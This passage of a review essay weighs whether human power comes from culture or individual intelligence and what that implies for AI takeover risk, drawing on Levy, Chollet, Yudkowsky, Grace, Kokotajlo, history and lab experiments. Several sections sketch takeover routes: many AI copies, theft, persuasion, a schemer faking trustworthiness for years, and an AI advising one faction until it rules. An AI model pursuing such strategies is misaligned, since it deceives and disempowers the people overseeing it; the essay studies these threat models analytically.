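Levy then concedes much of the argument. Machines that developed their own culture might have a better one than ours. They could adjust the habits that decide which innovations spread, or simulate variants of a culture and adopt the ones that do well. Their cultural gains could then build on one another, in what Levy calls a cultural ratchet. Such a civilization of AIs could dominate people, and Levy spends the rest of the paper trying to explain why it would not want to.

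Groups reason best when their members really differ, because members of like-minded groups drift into groupthink and push one another to extremes. AIs that wanted to make discoveries would therefore value variety of opinion. They could try to simulate it, but using the variety that already exists among humans might be more efficient. Humans are most useful in this role if they live well enough to pursue questions freely and do not fall too far behind the AIs, so the AIs would have a selfish reason to let humanity flourish. Levy thinks humans could keep up, since inventions spread even between hostile groups.

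I doubt that this reason is strong enough. Variety has value, but the last billion people could be worth very little to a civilization of machines compared with the land and energy those people use. The motive also fades as the machines run out of questions on which people can help. Even if it lasted, it would protect people's welfare and curiosity without giving them any say. An AI could take control of the future and still support people generously, just as a government can fund its universities well without giving professors any part in its decisions.

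Levy concedes that the paper offers no decisive argument. Superintelligent machines, Levy admits, might solve every problem without any culture, build a culture that harms people more than it helps them, or learn to simulate diversity well enough that they no longer need humans. Levy calls for detailed models of these processes. In another endnote, Levy adds that a machine need not be clever to be dangerous, and asks readers to imagine their fate in the hands of a toddler.

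### Chollet on civilization as the thing that improves

François Chollet, the creator of Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" in 2017. Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, quotes its main claims. A scientist who makes a breakthrough leans on computers, colleagues, notes and notation, and may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor matters to a chip. Civilization is the system that improves itself. It has been doing so for a long time, at a roughly linear pace, and AI will join in without changing the pace much. Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

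Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist. He thinks all intelligence is specialized for a particular situation, so an octopus is good at being an octopus and a human at being human. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that this average includes worlds without any patterns, unlike ours.

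Coin tosses make this precise. Suppose a coin may be biased and you have seen M heads and N tails. Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. A rule that always answers "73 per cent" is slightly better for one particular coin but bad for most others, so Laplace's rule is more general. If the tosses alternate perfectly, Laplace's rule stays near one half while a person spots the pattern, so the person is more general still. A mind more general than ours is possible in the same sense. This answers the theorem but not Chollet's milder point that every mind needs experience of its surroundings. Yudkowsky accepts that point, but he and Chollet disagree about whether getting enough experience takes decades or days.

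Chollet argues that if intelligence were what mattered, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, and they do not. Yudkowsky replies that people are too alike for this to be strong evidence. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic parts, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to build on, so complex abilities end up in everybody or nobody. Similarly, the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket is not evidence about whether humans can reach the Moon. Any argument Chollet uses to cap machine intelligence should also have capped humans at about the level of chimpanzees.

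Hanson and Levy reply that if humans surpassed chimpanzees mainly by accumulating culture, the gap between the two species is evidence of what culture can do and a poor guide to what a better brain would do alone. Experiments with apes and children offer evidence on whether culture does explain the gap.

Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could reinvent it alone and then beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, played against itself, and was far better than any human within three days. Chollet's position seems to require that no single agent can do much better on any problem than a civilization that has worked hard on it. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to that general rule, and Kasparov's chess win against a crowd of voters is similar evidence.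 Chollet would have to explain why designing AI is an exception.

Go may be a special case, because its rules are complete and a program can play a game in moments, so its mistakes do no harm. People learned that badly processed cassava is poisonous only after years in which some of them fell ill. Yudkowsky asks why a general reasoner could not also teach itself, given that humanity had no outside teachers. But humanity learned from the real world and had to wait for real events, and a machine can avoid that wait only where it has a good enough simulation. Writing software is closer to Go than medicine is, since a program can test its own code in seconds, though training a large new model still takes time and a great many chips.

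Chollet says that when one part of a system speeds up, other parts hold it back. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would still need computers, and that this would be plenty. His estimate depends heavily on how much of the work resists speeding up. A fiftyfold gain implies that no more than about 2 per cent does. If waiting for experiments takes a fifth of the time, and researchers find no way to need fewer of them, progress can never go more than five times faster, however quickly they think. Neither writer had data on which of these shares is closer to the truth.

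Chollet's claim of linear progress is the weakest part of the essay. Crivello and Yudkowsky both point to economic output, which has grown exponentially for centuries. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who shared Chollet's view that intelligence alone rarely brings influence, also rejected the claim, because discoveries become tools for making more discoveries. Chollet had particular sciences in mind, though, and argued that physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that for recent science but blames bureaucracy, which one unified mind would not have, though this explanation seems hard to check.

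Chollet says that "we are our tools" and that most human intelligence is therefore outside the brain. Yudkowsky asks why that should slow down an AI whose tools are built in. A person with a calculator has to stop thinking, press keys and read a screen, while an AI could exchange data with its calculators, memory and programs continuously and very fast. This seems right for tools that process information, but not for physical tools such as microscopes and steelworks, which can't be built into an AI.

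Crivello adds that AI can be scaled up in ways that people cannot. Chollet argued that because none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself, a superhuman AI could not do so either. Crivello replies that engineers who had one such AI could run a million copies of it. The distributed version of AlphaGo used about as much power as 50,000 human brains, and Crivello doubts that 50,000 people would have played better.

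### Grace on what a lone genius can do

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives a plainer version of the argument from culture. Alice, a Stone Age genius, may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob, an average American today, can order drinks from other continents. Grace writes that human-level intelligence by itself achieves about one piece of rope after millions of lifetimes.

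Grace's more useful argument is about scale. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So we should not expect a system slightly cleverer than a person to invent better weapons by itself. People who do expect this are comparing the machine to one human when they should compare it to a society, and are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand. A worker who is twice as clever gets a somewhat bigger share of the same technology as everyone else, not technology that is twice as good.

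Grace notes an exception for problems that depend on the best single mind. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty nine and no one can solve a ten, the first AI to solve a ten surpasses the best human and all of humanity at once. A lone AI is therefore most dangerous in tasks where a single idea matters more than a lot of labour, such as finding a flaw in a widely used code.

Grace also disputes Yudkowsky's claim that humans are all nearly alike in ability. In chess, about 2,000 rating points separate the best players from the worst, and the gap between an amateur and somebody who moves at random may be no larger. However, much of the range among human players comes from study, so it is weaker evidence of differences between brains than it appears.

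The obvious reply is that a factor of a hundred thousand is no longer reassuring if somebody can run a hundred thousand copies of the AI. A reader made roughly this point beneath Grace's essay, adding that copies would also think and communicate faster than people. In a forum thread titled *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, another reader argued that most recent progress in AI came from a few insights by a small number of people, not from the thousands of small ones Hanson describes. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a longer response, starts from the view that superhuman AI probably could overpower humanity and examines each of Grace's objections as a possible reason to think otherwise.

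Grace had allowed for copies, saying that society-sized achievements need a society-sized entity and that a large set of AI systems could be one. The essay's conclusion covers only a small number of systems that are moderately better than people. Whether a hundred thousand copies of one model count as a lone AI is a separate question. To rule out a takeover by that many copies, a defender would need the stronger claim, listed in *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, that no number of copies could outdo humanity's numbers and diversity. Grace does not make that claim. Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern but sees no way to conclude that disaster is overwhelmingly likely.

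### What training on human writing leaves out

The comparison with Alice fails for a modern language model, which is trained on much of what people have written. Grace guesses that AI systems would easily beat people at drawing on humanity's stock of information.

How much of premise 2 remains depends on what written text leaves out. Some skills may be impossible to put into words. A surgical textbook can describe a stitch without conveying how hard to pull the thread. Levy argues that if part of culture is bodily in this way, an AI would need a suitable body to acquire it. This would hamper an AI working in a laboratory or workshop far more than one that writes software, trades shares or sends emails. An AI that needed manual skills could also pay people who have them.

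Local knowledge, by contrast, is missing because nobody wrote it down or because it changes too quickly. No book records that the pipe maker would switch to plastic at $11,000 a tonne. Grace gives the example of a factory, which contains its builders' thinking even though its present owner could not explain half of it. An AI cannot read such things in advance, but it could learn many of them as a new manager does, by asking questions and watching what happens. That takes time and requires the staff to talk to it.

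Staff may not want to give an AI important work. People cannot see what its values are, and Grace thinks this gives them a reason to prefer a human even when the AI would do the work just as well. A model cannot gain their trust just by learning from text, but it can learn how trustworthy people behave and act that way for years, as a patient schemer also would.

Legal standing is harder for an AI to imitate. It cannot own a patent, sign a lease or sue a customer who does not pay, and the money it earns goes to its owner. If most of a person's power comes from buying what society makes, an AI without wages or property is at a severe disadvantage, however much it has read. Grace thinks this is one reason even very capable systems might gain power slowly.

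More training could reduce an AI's gaps in skill and local knowledge. But people choose whether to grant it trust and legal standing, which gives civilization a defence that doesn't depend on being smarter than the AI. This defence protects best against an AI that wants to get rich honestly. In Hanson's description of the local explosion, the AI grows by theft as well as by innovation, and it doesn't need the right to own property in order to steal. It does need people not to notice, or not to act in time, and an AI that stole enough to grow into a threat to the world that quickly would be hard to miss.

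Persuasion would get around the same defence more quietly. Grace imagines AI systems that hold no property, cannot vote and are distrusted everywhere, but speak so movingly about their own oppression that people are always at risk of handing them power. An AI that won people over this way would have human allies with bank accounts, votes and keys, so arguments about what a lone mind can do would no longer apply to it.

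## What history and archaeology show about the source of human power

Hanson, Levy and Chollet all rely on premise 1, the claim that human power comes mainly from accumulated culture and social organization. Much of the evidence concerns people who were cut off from their own society or from a larger one nearby. Anthropologists treat these episodes as natural experiments because the people had ordinary human brains and lacked only the right culture.

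### Explorers who starved where others lived well

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two ships to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route along the top of North America. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) says that no British polar expedition had ever been better equipped. It carried a large library and food for three years. In 1846 ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. Boyd, in *Culture*, puts the number of dead at 129. He adds that Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had raised their children in the region for at least 700 years.

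The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen reached the same island in 1903 and spent two winters there. He sought out the Netsilik, the Inuit people of the area, who showed him how to sew clothes from animal skins, catch seals and drive dog teams. The expedition survived both winters and later became the first to complete the passage.

Seal hunting is an example of how much there was to learn. Seals keep breathing holes open in the winter ice. The Netsilik camped where snow covered the ice, because on bare ice a seal hears footsteps and goes elsewhere. A hunter opened a hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler to plan the harpoon thrust. The hunter then covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the gap and stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The harpoon's head came off in the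 seal but stayed tied to a line. A newcomer who left out one of these steps might catch nothing and have no way to tell which step was missing.

Group size complicates the comparison. Franklin's officers had more than a hundred men to feed, whereas Amundsen had six companions and the Netsilik lived in small groups. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed two ships' crews, so ignorance need not explain every death, but it does explain why not even a few of the men managed to live as the Netsilik did.

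Robert Burke's attempt to cross Australia from south to north failed in a similar way. According to Henrich and McElreath's *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Burke left a base camp at Cooper's Creek in 1860 with William Wills, two other men, five camels, a horse and food for twelve weeks. They took eight weeks to reach the north coast. On the way back they ate their pack animals, and one man, Gray, died. Local Aboriginal people gave the other three cakes made from a plant called nardoo. The explorers later tried to make their own by grinding the seeds and mixing the powder with water, as they had seen others do. Levy notes that they failed to roast the seeds before grinding them. The unroasted nardoo satisfied their hunger but deprived them of vitamin B, and probably hastened the deaths of Burke and Wills. The fourth man, King, survived because local people took him in.

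These stories show that capable, desperate adults could not work out in a year or two what a people had learned over centuries. They do not show how often newcomers fail, because the cases became famous by ending badly. Henrich told Maclean's, in *Humans' capacity for culture is the key to our success*, "I've got a library of these things", but a collection of failures leaves out the parties that coped. Unlike Burke, a lone AI would probably know the roasting step, because people have since written it down many times and a language model would have trained on their books.

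### Societies that lost what they knew

If culture holds more than any individual can work out, a society that loses part of its culture should struggle to get it back. The best-documented case is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. Boyd and colleagues report that two explorers who wintered there in 1853 and 1861 found the Polar Inuit without kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep heat in. They could not hunt caribou and caught few fish, although the local streams were full of Arctic char.

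Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with all these tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow. For forty years they had remembered that the tools existed, but nobody had been able to rebuild them. They took them up again so quickly that a lack of need cannot explain why they had gone without them. Their new kayaks were at first large and broad, like those of the visitors, but over the next half-century became small and sleek, like those of West Greenland.

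Tasmania is a much more famous but weaker example. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. In the 1960s the archaeologist Rhys Jones excavated heaps of discarded shells there and found no fish bones from the last 3,500 years or so. Pointed bone tools disappeared at about the same time. Jones suggested that a small, isolated population had forgotten how to fish and lost many of its tools. In 2004 Henrich developed the idea into a mathematical model in which a small population has too few gifted learners to make up for the mistakes people make in copying. Henrich wrote that the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more.

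Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) traced the "hundreds" to Jones's guess at the combined total for several mainland tribes (*The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology*). Researchers have systematically counted food-getting tools for only five Aboriginal peoples.

| People | Kinds of tool | Parts in all tools |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte, central Australia | 16 | 42 |
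| Pitapita, inland Queensland | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt, an island off the north coast | 13 | 32 |
| Tiwi, islands off the north coast | 11 | 14 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |

Collard and colleagues conclude that the Tasmanians were at the low end of the normal range. That is fair, but the three island peoples also have the three simplest tool kits, roughly as Henrich would expect. The two mainland peoples, though, live in dry country where food is unreliable, which could explain their extra tools just as well, and five cases are too few to decide between the two explanations.

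The evidence that Tasmanians forgot how to fish is no stronger. The old fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals they ate, in which case they may never have fished. Some historical records describe Tasmanians eating fish when Europeans arrived. They may also have chosen not to fish because they had plenty of shellfish and seals. The first farmers in Britain ate nothing from the sea, even when they lived beside it, while their population was growing.

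The Tasmanians stopped making bone points, probably about 4,000 years ago. Bone points are easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder. If they had enough people to keep making those, they had enough to keep making bone points, so they probably just stopped needing them. One suggestion is that they had used the points to make clothing.

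Premise 1 does not need the Tasmanian decline, because it concerns where human power comes from and not whether isolation reduces it. *Cultural Evolution* (2015) mentions another Tasmanian story that supports the premise better. In 1822 Alexander Pearce and seven other convicts escaped from a prison camp on the island, ran out of food and resorted to cannibalism. Tasmanians had lived there for thousands of years with eleven kinds of tool.

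### Counting tools across islands and continents

Single cases are easy to dispute, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many societies. If culture is a collective product, larger populations should have more and better tools. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd (2010) tested this on ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Islands suit the question because the sea makes it fairly clear who belongs to a population and how much contact it has with others. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tools each society used to get food from the sea and calculated the average number of parts per tool.

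Both numbers rose with population. Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71. Between the two, each tenfold rise in population goes with roughly twice as many kinds of tool. The result held when Kline and Boyd allowed for how closely anthropologists had studied each society and for the risk that food would run out. Contact with other islands seemed to matter too. The science writer Matt Ridley compares Yap, a small but well-connected island group that had 43 kinds of tool, to the remote Santa Cruz islands, which had a simpler kit.

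*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), which Collard also co-wrote, found the same pattern among 40 groups of farmers and herders. Population size accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent of the variation in their total number of parts. The risk of food shortage explained no further variation.

The link between population size and cultural complexity disappears among hunter-gatherers. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only the two on food producers supported it. The other six used data on hunter-gatherers, including 20 groups from around the world, 85 from western North America, and stone points from Texas that span more than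 12,000 years. In most of the six, the best predictor was the environment. Where food is unreliable, people make specialized tools, which tend to have more parts. The six studies are not fully independent, since one reanalysed the same 20 groups as another.

One of the six concerned fishing on the central coast of California between about 950 and 700 years ago, when people gave up nets for hooks and lines. The evidence suggests that they were adapting sensibly to having fewer partners, because the population was falling and a net needs a team, while one person can fish with a hook. The change looks like a loss of skill because nets catch more food per hour, but the researchers reasoned that forgetting would be slow and would send people back to an old technique. This change was quick, and the hooks were of a new kind.

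In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied that their theory depends on how many people share information, which a census doesn't measure. Hunter-gatherer bands that trade and intermarry may share information with many neighbours. Henrich's side objected that Collard had tested the theory on highly interconnected groups without measuring the connections. Collard and colleagues had already answered a related complaint by pointing out that researchers had mostly estimated the farming and hunter-gatherer populations in the same way, and that Henrich's side cited the farming results with approval. They added that hunter-gatherers have the most complex tools where the land is poorest, and poor land generally supports fewer people.

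Henrich and colleagues are right about the theory, which was always about people who learn from one another. But if only connected population counts, and nobody has measured it for hunter-gatherers, then the hunter-gatherer data cannot support the theory either, and its best field evidence comes from ten islands and 40 farming groups. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact*, published in 2023, still calls the link between population and tools "highly debated". By contrast, the entry on cumulative culture in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives population size "a key role".

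Researchers cite the Polar Inuit on both sides of the debate over population size and tool complexity. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012), by the anthropologist Dwight Read, uses them and another small Greenland population as evidence that a few hundred people can maintain a complex set of tools. Boyd and colleagues use them to show how a small population can lose some of its best tools. Both can be true, since a small society may manage well for a long time and still be at risk of losing its kayaks in a single epidemic.

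This dispute matters less than its intensity suggests. Vaesen and colleagues offer specialization as one alternative explanation. Large farming societies have smiths and carpenters who spend their lives on one craft, and neither of the two supporting studies accounted for this. But specialization is a form of social organization, so it would support premise 1 just as well as gifted learners would. The environmental explanation accounts for why some peoples need more tools than others, but it does not suggest that a hunter could invent those tools alone.

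### Apes, children and Pinker's rival account

These comparisons are all between humans, whose brains are much alike, so they reveal little about what the brain contributes. To study that, researchers compare humans with other apes. In the best-known study, from 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged about two and a half. Some tests were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as understanding a pointing hand or copying a demonstrated solution. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on the physical tests and much better on the social ones. In a profile by CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, Henrich likewise names social learning as the mental skill in which humans most exceed other species.

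In an experiment Levy describes, copying even made the children look less intelligent. An adult pulled sweets closer with a rake, holding it teeth down so that many sweets slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees who had watched this turned the rake over and used the flat edge, which worked better, while children copied the adult. Exact copying seems foolish with a rake, but it works well for preparing nardoo, where a learner cannot see which step makes the food safe. Henrich estimates that a chimpanzee gets perhaps five per cent of what it knows from others and works out the rest for itself.

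The children in these tests were very young, so the results leave out much of how the human brain develops later. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning too, but they have had years of schooling, tools and conversation, so testing them doesn't measure the brain alone either.

Pinker, whose view Levy calls the Martian model, attributes the same human success first to individual reasoning. On this view, which he shares with the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, other animals have mental abilities that evolved for particular jobs, such as choosing a mate or finding food, while humans can also reason about cause and effect in situations their ancestors never met. They build a mental model of how an animal or a material behaves, think of a trap or a poison that exploits it, and improve the idea through trial and error within their own lifetimes.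 Learning from others was a second advantage, which made good ideas easier to acquire.

Boyd and colleagues accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they deny that this is enough to explain how humans came to live almost everywhere on land. The two sides mostly agree that a good brain is necessary but disagree about how much it explains by itself.

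The Inuit bow shows why we can rarely tell from an old tool whether its makers reasoned out the design or reached it through copying and small changes. A bow's back stretches when the archer draws it, and wood resists stretching less well than squeezing. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so they lashed a web of sinew, which is strong under tension, to the back of the bow. They probably lashed the sinew rather than gluing it because they had no glue that would hold in the damp cold. The same bow could have come from bowyers who understood the problem and reasoned their way to the answer, as Pinker would expect, or from generations of bowyers who made small changes, half by accident, and copied whichever bows shot best.

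No known species has great individual intelligence and hardly any culture, or a rich culture and modest intelligence, so there is no proper test of how much each contributes to human power. Boyd and colleagues know of no convincing case in which another animal has accumulated complex techniques that an individual could not learn alone. Humans have far more of both than any other species, and each helped the other grow, because a better brain can absorb more culture and a richer culture makes a better brain more useful. Comparing human societies can't show how much the brain matters either. Brains vary little within our species while cultures vary enormously, so differences between societies will mostly reflect culture however important the brain is.

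The explorers and the lost kayaks are therefore good evidence about what unaided humans fail to do, but weak evidence about what a much more capable mind could do in the same place. AI developers can run part of the missing comparison by training a small model and a large one on the same human writing. The large one usually does better, so individual capacity makes some difference even when the culture is held constant.

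### Small forces that overcame large societies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) offers three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century to the claim that social organization decides every contest. If it did, a few hundred foreigners should not have been able to bring down an empire. Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, was responding to the idea that an AI would need godlike technology, or more power than everyone else combined, to take over the world.

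Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. He marched to the coast, defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. In 1520 the people of the capital rose up and drove out the Spaniards, who suffered heavy losses. Cortés came back the next year and took the city.

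By then Cortés commanded about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies, many from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. A historian writing for Oxford University Press puts the Spanish share of the attackers at less than one per cent. The familiar story obscures this, partly because, as Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* points out, it comes mostly from Cortés and his soldiers.

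Francisco Pizarro had only 168 soldiers when he entered the Inca empire in 1532. He came to a meeting with the emperor on a promise of peace, ambushed him and took him hostage. Pizarro later had him killed and won over some of the Inca generals, who helped him take the capital, Cuzco. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control Indian Ocean trade and had seized strategic ports around the ocean by 1513. He usually had about 1,000 European soldiers. Some of his opponents had more cannon than he did, and he too depended on local allies.

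Readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease mostly explained the conquests. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, and an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the Inca before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox arrived after Cortés had already seized the emperor, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that no plague helped Albuquerque. This is a good reply about Mexico, but Albuquerque's success is a weaker answer. He captured ports and did not try to overthrow the empires behind them, whereas both conquests in which a few hundred men brought down an empire involved an epidemic.

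A defender of premise 1 can also reply that the invaders brought a civilization with them, since steel, horses, gunpowder and ocean-going ships were the work of many societies over many centuries. Kokotajlo doubts that equipment was enough. He thinks 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training would not have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country better. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. But lessons passed from one conqueror to the next are also culture, so on this reading the conquistadors won as members of one society fighting another, rather than as clever individuals.

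That rescues premise 1 but makes it less reassuring, because it means 168 people can carry enough of a civilization to defeat a much larger one. A language model also carries a great deal of a civilization. But the Inca had never seen a horse or a gun, whereas everything a model learns from human writing is already available to humans. An AI would have to find a comparable advantage, either by discovering something new or by using old knowledge faster and better than anyone else. Both depend on individual ability, about which the conquests provide very little evidence.

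The conquests are more informative about allies. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk Kokotajlo gave the same year, describes conquest as a mostly diplomatic process. An invader wins one fight and gains allies, uses them to win the next, and becomes the one everyone expects everyone else to obey. Mexico's peoples were often enemies, and some wanted help against the Aztecs, the strongest power in the region. To a Tlaxcalan in 1521, it may have looked as if Tlaxcala had finally beaten the Aztecs with the help of a few useful foreigners. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could likewise begin as an adviser to one human faction and end up as the real ruler.

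The Spaniards also needed an existing society to support them. Asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, as Franklin's men did. Cortés and Pizarro nearly starved too. They succeeded where they found an empire whose farmers already paid tribute and whose nobles already gave orders, and they kept much of that system running under Spanish rule. A lone AI that had to build its own mines and factories would be in Franklin's position, but it could succeed as Pizarro did if it took over working ones, along with the people who run them.

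The defenders also did not learn in time, despite their larger numbers. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. His forces had clearly found ways to beat the Spaniards, but they could not retake Cuzco. His followers lost heart, and he retreated. By then the Spaniards held the capital and had local allies.

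## Experiments with groups of people

Comparisons between real societies cannot show how much a bigger group helps, because societies that differ in size also differ in climate, food and trade. In a laboratory, researchers can change the size of a group, or the links between its members, and give everyone the same task. But most participants are university students, and few spend more than an hour or so on the problem.

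Many of these experiments use a *transmission chain*, in which each person learns from the one before, tries the task and leaves a result for the next. Each step counts as a generation. Other experiments keep the same people together for many rounds and let them see one another's work.

### Larger groups and more people to copy

Maxime Derex, an evolutionary biologist, and three colleagues at the University of Montpellier published the best-known test in *Nature* in 2013. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each man watched a video on how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew one of the two on a computer in each of 15 rounds. The program scored each drawing by how much food the tool would catch. Between rounds, players could see the others' scores and copy a design.

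Most players' first tools were worse than the one in the video. By the end, the groups of 8 and 16 had tools at least as good as the video's. The groups of 16 did about as well as the groups of 8, so the benefit of a larger group may level off early.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse. The dispute was about the net, the harder tool to make, and chance plays a large part in whether a group keeps making it. Derex's team estimated that a person working alone would have an 80 per cent chance of drawing the arrowhead in the last round. At that rate, if players had no influence on one another, both members of a pair would draw arrowheads 64 per cent of the time, but all the members of a group of 16 would do so less than 3 per cent of the time. A large group therefore nearly always includes somebody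 who still makes nets, even if belonging to the group doesn't improve anyone's skill.

Andersson and Read argued that belonging to a large group made people less likely to succeed at making the net. *Derex et al. reply* (2014) reported the opposite tendency, but it was not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that large groups are less likely to lose a difficult skill, which fits the Polar Inuit's loss of kayak-making.

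Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied the number of demonstrators, or people each learner could copy. In the first experiment, beginners had to reproduce a symbol with complicated image-editing software, and each generation left its work and instructions for the next. Chains with five people in each generation improved over ten generations, while chains with one did not. The second experiment began with people trained to tie a difficult knot expertly. Learners with one demonstrator lost the skill faster than learners with five. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone who had five demonstrators did better than those who had one.

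The learners with five demonstrators mostly copied whoever had scored highest. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) tested whether having more people to learn from also helps when learners combine what several others know. Each of 80 students had 12 minutes to work on a 100-piece jigsaw, with no picture of the finished puzzle. The students formed ten chains of four generations, half with one person per generation and half with three. Everyone started from scratch but could see the previous generation's unfinished puzzles. Only the chains with three people per generation improved. The number of different pieces that their members had placed between them also rose from one generation to the next, which suggests that people were copying parts of the solution from more than one puzzle.

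### Paper planes and the limits of memory

Caldwell and Millen (2010) expected the same pattern with paper planes in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory* but did not find it. Their 300 participants formed 30 chains of ten. Each person watched one, two or three others, depending on the chain, for five minutes, then had five minutes to build a plane and earned an extra ten pence for every metre it flew. Planes improved along the chains with one or two demonstrators but not significantly along those with three, and no condition was better overall. Caldwell and Millen suspected that the largest groups were too hurried, since a new person joined every 100 seconds and each finished plane soon left the display.

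Caldwell later joined a team that removed this problem by giving people the same time to study each plane. The team tested 543 students over eight generations (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*).

| Condition | Change in flight distance, first to eighth plane |
|---|---|
| One person building eight planes alone | +1.38 m |
| Chain with one demonstrator | +1.21 m |
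| Chain with two demonstrators | +0.22 m |
| Chain with four demonstrators | −0.23 m |

The bigger groups did start with an advantage. Their best first plane flew further, and their planes varied more, which gave later builders more to choose from. But people copied less accurately when they had more planes to look at. Fay and colleagues suggest that the planes overloaded working memory, which holds only about four chunks of information at a time. Participants could not skip the bad planes, whereas those in the net and knot experiments could go straight to the best performer. Planes are also harder to combine than jigsaws, because a wing from one design may ruin another.

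If memory limited how much participants learned from each other, these results are poor evidence about what a machine could learn from a crowd. A mind that could compare a thousand planes at once would learn more from the same group than any member did. Yudkowsky's imagined scientist, who has read every paper in a field, would have the same advantage.

Learning from others also depends on what the learner can see. Derex, Godelle and Raymond (2012), in *Social learners require process information to outperform individual learners*, had 120 people in groups of five build virtual fishing nets over 15 rounds. The order of the steps affected how well a net worked, but it could not be seen in the finished net. People who could replay their companions' construction step by step did significantly better than people who worked alone, while those who could see only the finished nets did not. Burke's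 party had the same problem with nardoo. A lone AI would face it wherever people have published a result but not the method, which is common in industry but much less common in cookery.

### Groups that share less

More contact does not always help either. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked 144 students, in 24 groups of six, to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. Each player had 72 attempts and combined three ingredients in each. Two of the 56 possible opening combinations unlocked a new ingredient, each starting a separate line of development, A or B. Further combinations led to a second and a third ingredient on the same line. The best next step then required the third ingredient from both lines.

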